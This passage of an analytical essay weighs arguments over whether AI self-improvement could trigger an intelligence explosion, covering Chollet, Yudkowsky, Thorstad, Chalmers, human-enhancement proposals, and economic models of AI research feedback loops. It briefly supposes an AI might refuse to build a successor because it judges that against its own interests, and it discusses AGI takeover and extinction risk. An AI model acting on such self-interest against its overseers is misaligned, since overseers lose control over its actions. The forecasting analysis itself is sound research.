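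Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, would create superhuman AI, and that this AI would contribute to progress without taking it over. Yudkowsky pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. People share ideas slowly through speech and writing, so a group's ability grows much more slowly than its size. AI systems might share what they know far more efficiently. This argument answers Chollet, but it is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts that rely on having millions of AI researchers.

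Chollet's best argument is that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks. He said that science already improves itself, since better tools lead to better science, yet physics and medicine had advanced at a roughly constant pace despite growing effort. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science hadn't accelerated, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the limits of human brains. In a thought experiment, he suggested that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be a drastic change.

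The dispute depends on the figure of 50, which was a guess. Yudkowsky's other reply is that growth in world GDP refutes Chollet's claim about linear progress. He is right, but steady exponential growth shows only that bottlenecks don't always stop a feedback loop, not that a loop can make years of progress happen in months.

AlphaGo Zero is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that machines are not limited to human performance, but Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Patel and Naam now disagree about whether AI research is enough like Go for the result to carry over.

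Whether Chollet was right that self-improvement had been going on for a long time also depends on what the term covers. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear explosion and a savings account both contain feedback loops, but the explosion is much faster. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), complain that people use very different definitions of recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the term even when humans still do almost all of the work, and by that definition Chollet was right that it had already begun.

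In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. This brought him closer to Yudkowsky on one point, because the definition allows one system to be more general than another, even if no system is perfectly general.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

Thorstad avoids most of this dispute by granting, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the third premise. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

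A singularity requires extraordinary growth in intelligence. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. Many advocates therefore assume a curve with a vertical asymptote. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

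Rapid growth often slows before it reaches a singularity. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted population growth at the time, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's reply to Bostrom shows how much depends on one assumption. Bostrom wrote the growth of intelligence as:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

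Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain another unit of intelligence. Suppose that AI does the design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth has a vertical asymptote.
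- If it doubles whenever intelligence doubles, growth is only linear.

To defend falling recalcitrance, meaning that improvements get easier to make, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more on research. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, which refutes Bostrom's use of the trend.

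Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

Thorstad is probably right that improvements to AI will get harder to find, but this alone doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion. Chip performance rose exponentially for decades because research effort grew quickly enough to compensate. In an AI feedback loop, each improvement could increase the research effort available for the next. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of effort achieves, not how much effort AI could supply. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether research effort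 grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, which has to be measured.

His argument about bottlenecks has a similar gap. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, improving everything else can make it at most ten times faster. A limit like that would rule out growth towards infinity, but AI research running ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which is an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' informal sense.

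Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that if transistor counts measured intelligence, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would believe.

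The second point is persuasive, but the first depends on the choice of scale. On the standard chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noticed this problem in his own argument, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. Thorstad challenged advocates to find a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is a reasonable candidate. It doesn't fully meet his challenge, because developers were also using far more computing power each year, so the trend doesn't show how much AI would improve with the same resources.

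Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He observed that small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped create the computer, while an average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

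Chalmers can make a weaker claim, because he doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain takes about 49 generations. But one example from the 1940s can't show that returns will hold up for that many generations either.

So Thorstad shows that the philosophical arguments leave the strong hypothesis unsupported, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is impossible. He also sets aside weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. A burst of progress that stopped well short of godlike machines would be closer to those claims than to the strong hypothesis.

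### The obstacle Chalmers thought most likely

Chalmers sorted the ways an intelligence explosion could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, would stop gains in ability from leading to sustained further gains. Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to a narrow skill such as programming. Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using their abilities, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead.

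He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought an explosion was most likely to fail because people or AI systems chose not to pursue it. Governments might ban the research, or an advanced AI system might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

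## The view that enhanced humans could get there first

Some supporters of human enhancement are counting on governments to hold AI back in this way. Others think enhanced people could start the singularity, or hasten it, in an open race. The idea that enhanced humans could "get there first" covers at least three claims:

- Enhanced humans, alone or joined to machines, would themselves be the greater-than-human intelligence.
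- Enhanced researchers would build superintelligent AI sooner than ordinary researchers would.
- Enhanced humans will come first only if AI turns out to be slow or people hold it back.

These claims need different evidence. For example, researchers slightly cleverer than today's might hasten AI without being superhuman. People also confuse a forecast that enhancement will come first with a wish that it should, and most recent writing in favour of enhancement expresses the wish.

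### Starting from a mind that already works

Vinge gave the classic argument that enhanced humans could be the greater-than-human intelligence. He called amplification "a much easier road" than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Extending a human mind leaves its working parts in place, so it doesn't require working out what a mind is and building all of it, as AI does. As a precedent, he offered the idea, which he admitted was conjectural, that biological life began as an add-on to more primitive life based on growing crystals.

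Most of the projects he proposed didn't involve touching the brain. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted software that would let people guide a program as well as take advice from it. He thought the internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

These examples are weaker evidence for his route than they once were. For some years a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs are now so good that a human partner adds little. The internet's largest contribution to superhuman intelligence may turn out to be the text people posted there, which AI companies used to train language models.

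"Algernon's law" is also a problem for the claim that evolution makes enhancement easy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, describes it in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). If evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably didn't help people reproduce, or it did harm. So if greater intelligence was an advantage, any simple change that increases it should have a drawback.

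Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this. Parents could select for intelligence more strongly than nature did. A brain that burns more energy would have been a burden to people who were short of food, but it would hardly matter now. Evolution also rewards only the number of descendants, while people may care more about intelligence. These are good reasons to think enhancement is possible, but they don't show that it's easier than building AI.

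The best-known forecast of this kind is Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with AI in 2045. He expects tiny machines in the brain to connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, after which more and more of a person's thinking would happen outside the skull. But he expects human-level AI much earlier than the merger, so he thinks enhanced humans will share in the singularity rather than start it.

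### Smarter people building smarter machines

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who also studies the genetics of intelligence, argued that people and machines would improve together. His essay *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, which Nautilus published in about 2015, begins with the difficulty of building AI. He compares the task to searching an almost endless space of possible programs for the few that think. Evolution needed trillions of creatures and billions of years to do this. Hsu cites a poll in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050 and superhuman AI less than 30 years later, but he suspects that such forecasts are overconfident.

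By 2050, he thinks, genetic enhancement will probably have begun, so the people who design the machines will be getting smarter too. He proposes this feedback loop:

1. Better human minds invent better methods of machine learning.
2. Scientists use those methods to work out which genetic variants affect intelligence.
3. Parents and doctors use that knowledge to produce children with better minds, who improve the methods again.

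He was already working on the middle step, using machine learning to predict human traits from DNA. He expected these predictions to improve suddenly once scientists had data from about a million genomes, which he thought would take about a decade.

Hsu cites Alan Turing and John von Neumann as evidence that exceptional minds matter. Both contributed to the idea of a computer that stores its program in memory. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, because Turing and von Neumann worked when computing was new and had easy discoveries left to make. Hsu could reply that exceptional people are more necessary when discoveries are harder. He quotes Noam Chomsky, who said in 1983 that many of the brightest students at MIT were choosing biology over physics, partly because biology still had discoveries within the reach of an intelligent human being.

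Hsu also found it hard to imagine people improving AI systematically without understanding it more deeply. This now looks wrong, because companies have made AI far more capable since 2015 while its inner workings have remained largely mysterious. The reason may be that AI research is, as Clark describes it, mostly scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. Enhanced researchers would make more difference if LeCun is right that current methods lack something essential, because then progress would depend on a new idea.

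Benson-Tilsen makes much the same prediction, but as a warning. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas with a lot of money and computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. He suggests that enhanced people would speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on very difficult ideas. Red research would gain indirectly, by attracting some of these people with money and status. Regulation might not speed up as much, because it depends less on new ideas. He set out to collect reasons why enhancement could be harmful, and he doesn't believe all of them as stated. Still, if he's right about Blue research, enhancement would bring advanced AI sooner.

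But the human part of the loop takes a generation. Hsu concedes that one would naively expect machines to improve faster than people, because a machine seems easier to modify than a species that changes one generation at a time. He replies that genomics will advance rapidly, and that ethical concerns will slow experiments on machines once they reach human level. Neither point shortens childhood. A child whose parents used enhancement in 2026 would turn 20 in about 2047, shortly before the 2050 date that Hsu started from. If Clark is right about 2028, that child would be about a year old when AI first built its own successor.

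Hsu thought enhanced humans would drive change over the next century but might eventually fall behind the machines.

### How slow AI would have to be

Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to produce many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On the usual IQ scale that is a score of about 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, so probably nobody like this has ever lived. He dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce", and thinks the method that will work is creating children from cells with many gene variants that favour intelligence.

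He wants to make AI safe. He believes AGI will kill everyone unless people solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals compatible with human ones, and he thinks the people alive today can't solve it. Enhanced people could help only if they grew up before AGI arrived, so his plan depends on AGI being decades away.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave a median date for AGI of around 2075. By AGI he meant a system that can transform the world the way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out. He gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years or so after that. He called these figures little more than guesses and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require.

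He argued that AGI probably needs several more major ideas about intelligence. Each might depend on the one before, so adding researchers would hardly speed up progress. Computing power had grown enormously, but the number of people doing deep, original work on intelligence had not. He also argued that AGI isn't necessarily close just because nobody can see what would prevent it. In the same way, he said, engineers have to know how to make a bridge hold weight, and it isn't enough that nobody has found a reason for it to fall.

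Benson-Tilsen debated these views with the AI researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski saw about a 50% chance of rapid, unbounded self-improvement by 2029. Benson-Tilsen mainly argued that people form many of their ideas for themselves. He said that a child largely works out what a chair is before attaching the word to it, and that a language model doesn't learn this way.

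Demski agreed that the language models of the time did badly on novel problems and needed far more data than people do, but he thought developers could fix both weaknesses. In a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, models had matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after training on about as much language as a human learns from. AI companies had also changed their methods twice in recent years, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers. And AI didn't have to match people at everything, because if it became good enough at AI research, it could help remove its own remaining weaknesses.

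Demski's last point is the hardest to answer, because current AI could have all the limitations that Benson-Tilsen describes and still automate most AI research. The debate's evidence on mathematics is also out of date. Demski complained that when he asked language models to prove new theorems, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. OpenAI has since reported a Navier–Stokes result that makes a median of 2075 harder to defend, although it doesn't show that AI forms concepts as a child does.

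Benson-Tilsen doesn't need a date that late. In *New cause area* (2026), he claimed only that nobody should be extremely confident that AGI will arrive soon, and gave a probability above 80% within 15 years as an example of overconfidence. That is reasonable, but 15 years is probably too short for his plan. One estimate in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* was that $200 million to $1 billion in funding could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If the work had started in 2026, the first few enhanced children would turn 20 in the 2050s.

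Others think even this is optimistic. Another commenter guessed that enhancement would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before they attempted larger changes. He expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence within a decade of that. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's overview, a researcher who had spent several years on enhancement before moving to AI alignment wrote that there wasn't nearly enough time for even one generation.

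### Halting AI to give people time

If AI development isn't slow on its own, people could try to slow it. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Yudkowsky sees human enhancement as a main way out once people have delayed AGI, because the delay would be unstable and much smarter people might solve alignment before it ended. This proposal doesn't imply that enhanced humans would get there first if AI companies carried on.

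Benson-Tilsen also regards a pause or slowdown as the top priority and enhancement as the long-term solution. Even if AGI will probably arrive within 15 years, he thinks it's worth having enhancement in 40 years instead of 50, because AGI might come late. He estimates that getting it ten years sooner would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by perhaps one percentage point.

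Vinge doubted that a halt could work. He thought automation gave such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. He had hoped enhancement would be safer but wasn't sure, since one of his reviewers had pointed out that enhanced individuals could form "a rather sinister elite". He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly.

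Benson-Tilsen defends his more hopeful view with a "reversal test", which Bostrom helped to devise. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AGI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if people today had exactly the best level of intelligence for avoiding disaster. So more intelligence would probably help, though Benson-Tilsen admits the argument isn't a proof. One critic, commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, observed that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Perhaps good judgement is scarcer than intelligence, and raising IQ wouldn't supply it.

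If the plan worked as intended, it might also delay the AI-driven singularity. Benson-Tilsen argues that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, and that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to see the danger and stop. But he also warns that enhanced people might speed up AI research, and he says he is still thinking about whether enhancement would reduce the risk overall. A world with millions of enhanced people could still be a singularity in Vinge's sense, but ordinary AI research wouldn't have started it.

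The idea has begun to attract funding. In April 2026, TsviBT invited scientists to apply for grants for projects to increase human intelligence, including genetic ones, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*. One grant round is very small compared with the effort going into AI.

### Why Bostrom expected machines to lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered biological enhancement clearly feasible and thought it could eventually produce people who were superintelligent in a weak sense. But he expected it to be slow and gradual compared with a breakthrough in AI, and he thought machines had far greater potential.

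Much of his reasoning concerns hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also be as big as a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers can edit software directly and copy it as often as they like, whereas a person who learns something useful has to teach it to everyone else.

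Machines' higher ceiling doesn't by itself mean that they would start an intelligence explosion first. Enhanced humans could in principle start one and then lose the lead to machines, as Hsu expected. Bostrom's conclusion about which comes first depends more on how long each generation of genetic enhancement takes. But like Hsu, he thought enhanced people would speed up science in general and so might hasten AI.

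Luke Muehlhauser also thought so, but he saw it as something that might be a reason not to pursue enhancement. He was running MIRI when he compared the two routes in 2013. He considered whether only a team of people with IQs above 200 could build safe AI, while researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could build dangerous AI through decades of trial and error. If that were true, enhancement would have to come first. He doubted it, and guessed that people in the lower range could solve the safety problem in 50 to 150 years if they weren't racing anyone. He thought they were more likely to lack rationality and philosophical skill than IQ.

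He worried most that a powerful enhancement would spread widely and speed up the whole economy, including AI research. He leaned towards thinking that slower growth gave people a better chance of making AI safe. Restricting enhancement to safety researchers would avoid the problem, but he thought the technology would be very hard to keep secret. He imagined one exception, a technique with a 10% chance of causing cancer, which a few dedicated safety researchers might accept while most AI researchers refused.

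Good's argument doesn't require machines to overtake enhanced humans. If people of today's ability can design a better AI, then an AI with the same ability can do so too, however clever people have become by then. Enhanced humans would still do better work until the machines caught up. But even if they improved faster than AI, they couldn't prevent AI from starting to improve itself unless they chose not to build an AI capable of it.

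## Whether the AI feedback loop can sustain itself

Thorstad's argument left open whether research effort in an AI feedback loop would grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have a standard way to quantify this question, and several have now tried to answer it for AI.

### Elasticity and the two drags on research

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. A constant elasticity works as an exponent. Here, discoveries are proportional to the number of researchers to the power of 0.5, so four times as many researchers make twice as many discoveries.

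In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built a model of technological growth from two elasticities. Toby Ord uses it as a starting point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, economists usually take it to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The other two letters describe the drags on research:

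- **Duplicated effort (λ, lambda):** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Jones assumed that it is never above 1.
- **Ideas getting harder to find (β, beta):** If β is zero, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If it is above zero, the percentage shrinks as technology advances.

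If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, then by the time technology is four times as good, it is improving at half the original percentage rate. Farming and Thorstad's example of semiconductors both show this pattern. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

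AI could supply extra researchers much more quickly than population growth does. If AI does all the research, the size of the workforce is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent of A.

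| Drags on research | Exponent of A | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| λ is less than β | Below 1 | Percentage growth slows, and the acceleration fades |
| λ equals β | Exactly 1 | Growth is exponential, at a steady percentage rate |
| λ is greater than β | Above 1 | Growth keeps accelerating, towards a vertical asymptote |

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62. But ideas are now harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Progress is about 15% faster overall, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.7, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

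In this model, the AI researchers get cheaper but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### What past software research suggests

It isn't necessary to measure λ and β separately to know whether λ is larger. When technology improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that:

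λ / β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. If it is above 1, a fully automated loop would accelerate even with fixed computing power.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers to represent effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort grew, which would make an intelligence explosion possible without any more chips.

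This is evidence for an explosion, but it relies on headcount being a good measure of effort. Researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments each year. If some of the progress came from that computing power, total effort grew faster than headcount, and the return to research was lower than the comparison implies.

The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly an explosion would unfold. Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that Chan and colleagues assume software would improve about 2.6 times as fast with twice as much research labour. They also estimate that each halving of computing needs would take 76% as long as the one before. Together, these figures correspond to a λ of about 1.4 and a β of about 1. This λ is optimistic, because a value above 1 means that researchers get more productive as their numbers grow.

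A λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 give the same ratio of 1.4. But each halving would take 87% as long as the last, and the nine halvings in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 25 months instead of 17. Progress would end up about three and a half times as fast as today, instead of more than ten times. The historical data could therefore correctly indicate whether progress would speed up or slow down, but give little indication of how quickly.

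### How strong the loop is now

These estimates apply when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The elasticities along this chain multiply, so if 1% more efficiency brings 2% more capability, and 1% more capability brings 0.3% more research effort, then 1% more efficiency brings 0.6% more research effort.

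The strength of the whole loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The acceleration can sustain itself only if the product is above 1. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point on this index.

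They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, the remaining number must therefore be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

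To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. They assume AI gave engineers little or no help at that time. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is an average productivity gain of about 9% per point (ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087).

The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, just over half of what it needs to sustain itself. The economists think the true figure for this period was lower, because the engineers very likely overestimated how much AI helped them. The engineers were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score.

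### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The return to research depends on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Other published estimates are very different, partly because some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and others cover every stage of development. The table shows how each estimate would change the threshold if research effort still tripled every year.

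| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already make the acceleration self-sustaining, but under the lowest, AI would have to help nearly five times as much as the engineers claimed.

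The estimate of research effort could be wrong too. It combines the growth in staff, about two to three times a year at the leading companies, with the growth in AI chips, about 3.3 times a year. The economists left out the computing power that companies now use to run AI systems that do research and programming, because the companies don't publish those figures. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the economists assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

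The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three. It comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power, and it assumes that a better algorithm has the same effect on capability as more computing power.

By contrast, there is almost no direct evidence on how much each point of capability adds to research. An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

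Cunningham and colleagues do think the loop is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were hardly any use. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI has also rapidly increased its spending on AI programmers, which suggests it finds them more valuable than before.

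Newer survey results support the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5 and the staff's estimates were accurate.

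### Why Naam gets a lower figure

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimated that it would have to be 5–10 times stronger. The difference could come largely from what they count as an increase in research.

A programmer who works four times as fast doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research. Naam cites OpenAI's finding that its researchers were using 124 times as many tokens each but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. Replacing 4 with 1.6 in the economists' formula gives a gain of about 3% per point and a loop strength of 0.19. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

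Company spending implies a similar figure. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour makes up a third of research effort and computing power the rest, a fourfold rise in labour productivity multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), which is again about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises less than workers' productivity, so their estimate of 9% is generous. But the number of experiments may understate progress, because AI could also help researchers choose better ones.

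The 15% calculation also leaves out Chan and colleagues' point that falling running costs let the same computers support more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this effect as a separate loop and show that it could push the total above the threshold even if the main loop fell short.

How much this helps depends on what additional AI researchers can achieve. Naam argues that when many AI agents work together on a hard problem, their results improve only with the logarithm of their number, or even more slowly. In Jones's terms, λ would then fall as the workforce grows. If progress were proportional to the natural logarithm of the number of researchers, λ would be 1 divided by that logarithm, or about 0.07 for a workforce of a million. The loop would then not accelerate if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

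An experiment by METR supports him. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human programmers also compete. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so other agents might do better.

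These tests set many agents to work on one problem, but an AI company has thousands of separate problems to solve. Naam agrees that extra agents help get through more work. A million AI researchers could therefore speed up AI development a great deal if progress comes mostly from many small improvements, but much less if it depends on a few difficult ideas.

### When researchers have to wait for computers

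AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, which take up most of AI companies' research compute. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models.

If AI labour can substitute for experiments, for instance by working out in advance which ideas will fail, a shortage of computers matters less. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for combining labour (L) and experiment compute (E) with equal weights is:

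research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose that the amount of experiment compute is fixed and the supply of AI labour is unlimited. The formula then gives these limits:

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that research effort can rise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

These are illustrative values, but they show again that a bottleneck can allow a very large speed-up before it takes effect.

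In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later worked with Cunningham, tried to estimate the real value from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. When computing gets cheaper, a company that can easily replace staff with computers should shift much of its budget towards computers. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of computers will run fewer useful experiments each year.

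Whitfill and Anson Ho therefore argued that *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would be direct evidence about the most important unknown in the model.

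### Improvements that work only on larger computers

Fixed computing power could also limit the loop if better algorithms help large models more than small ones. The calculations so far assume equal gains at every scale, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times a year for small ones.

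Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 10, capability is 1,000. Raising efficiency to 100 raises capability to 10,000. At an efficiency of 1,000, capability is still 10,000, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithm. AI researchers could therefore keep making discoveries without producing better AI.

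The economists think this limit may partly result from past choices. Companies were building ever larger computers, so they mostly had reason to look for algorithms that suited those computers. AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would have reason to look for algorithms that use it more efficiently, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but such algorithms may not exist, or may not improve as quickly.

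An acceleration may also end because AI can improve only part of the process, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Even the parts it can improve have limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues think such limits are likely to produce temporary growth spurts. They expect these mainly in work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less in the design of new kinds of model.

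### What the acceleration at Anthropic implies

In its November 2026 report from inside Anthropic, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with most of this acceleration and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

Even a loop too weak to sustain itself speeds up progress. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, every unit of progress from extra people or computers leads to another half a unit through AI, which leads to another quarter, and so on, for a total approaching two units. In general, a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s). On this simple model, a loop whose strength grew from zero to about 0.47 would be enough to explain the whole 1.9-fold increase. That is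 slightly below the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

The measurement would also fit a stronger loop that hasn't yet had its full effect. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require seeing whether progress kept accelerating after Anthropic stopped adding staff and computing power, which it hasn't done. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but its critics weren't convinced. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, some of them think Anthropic's progress comes from compute spending that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

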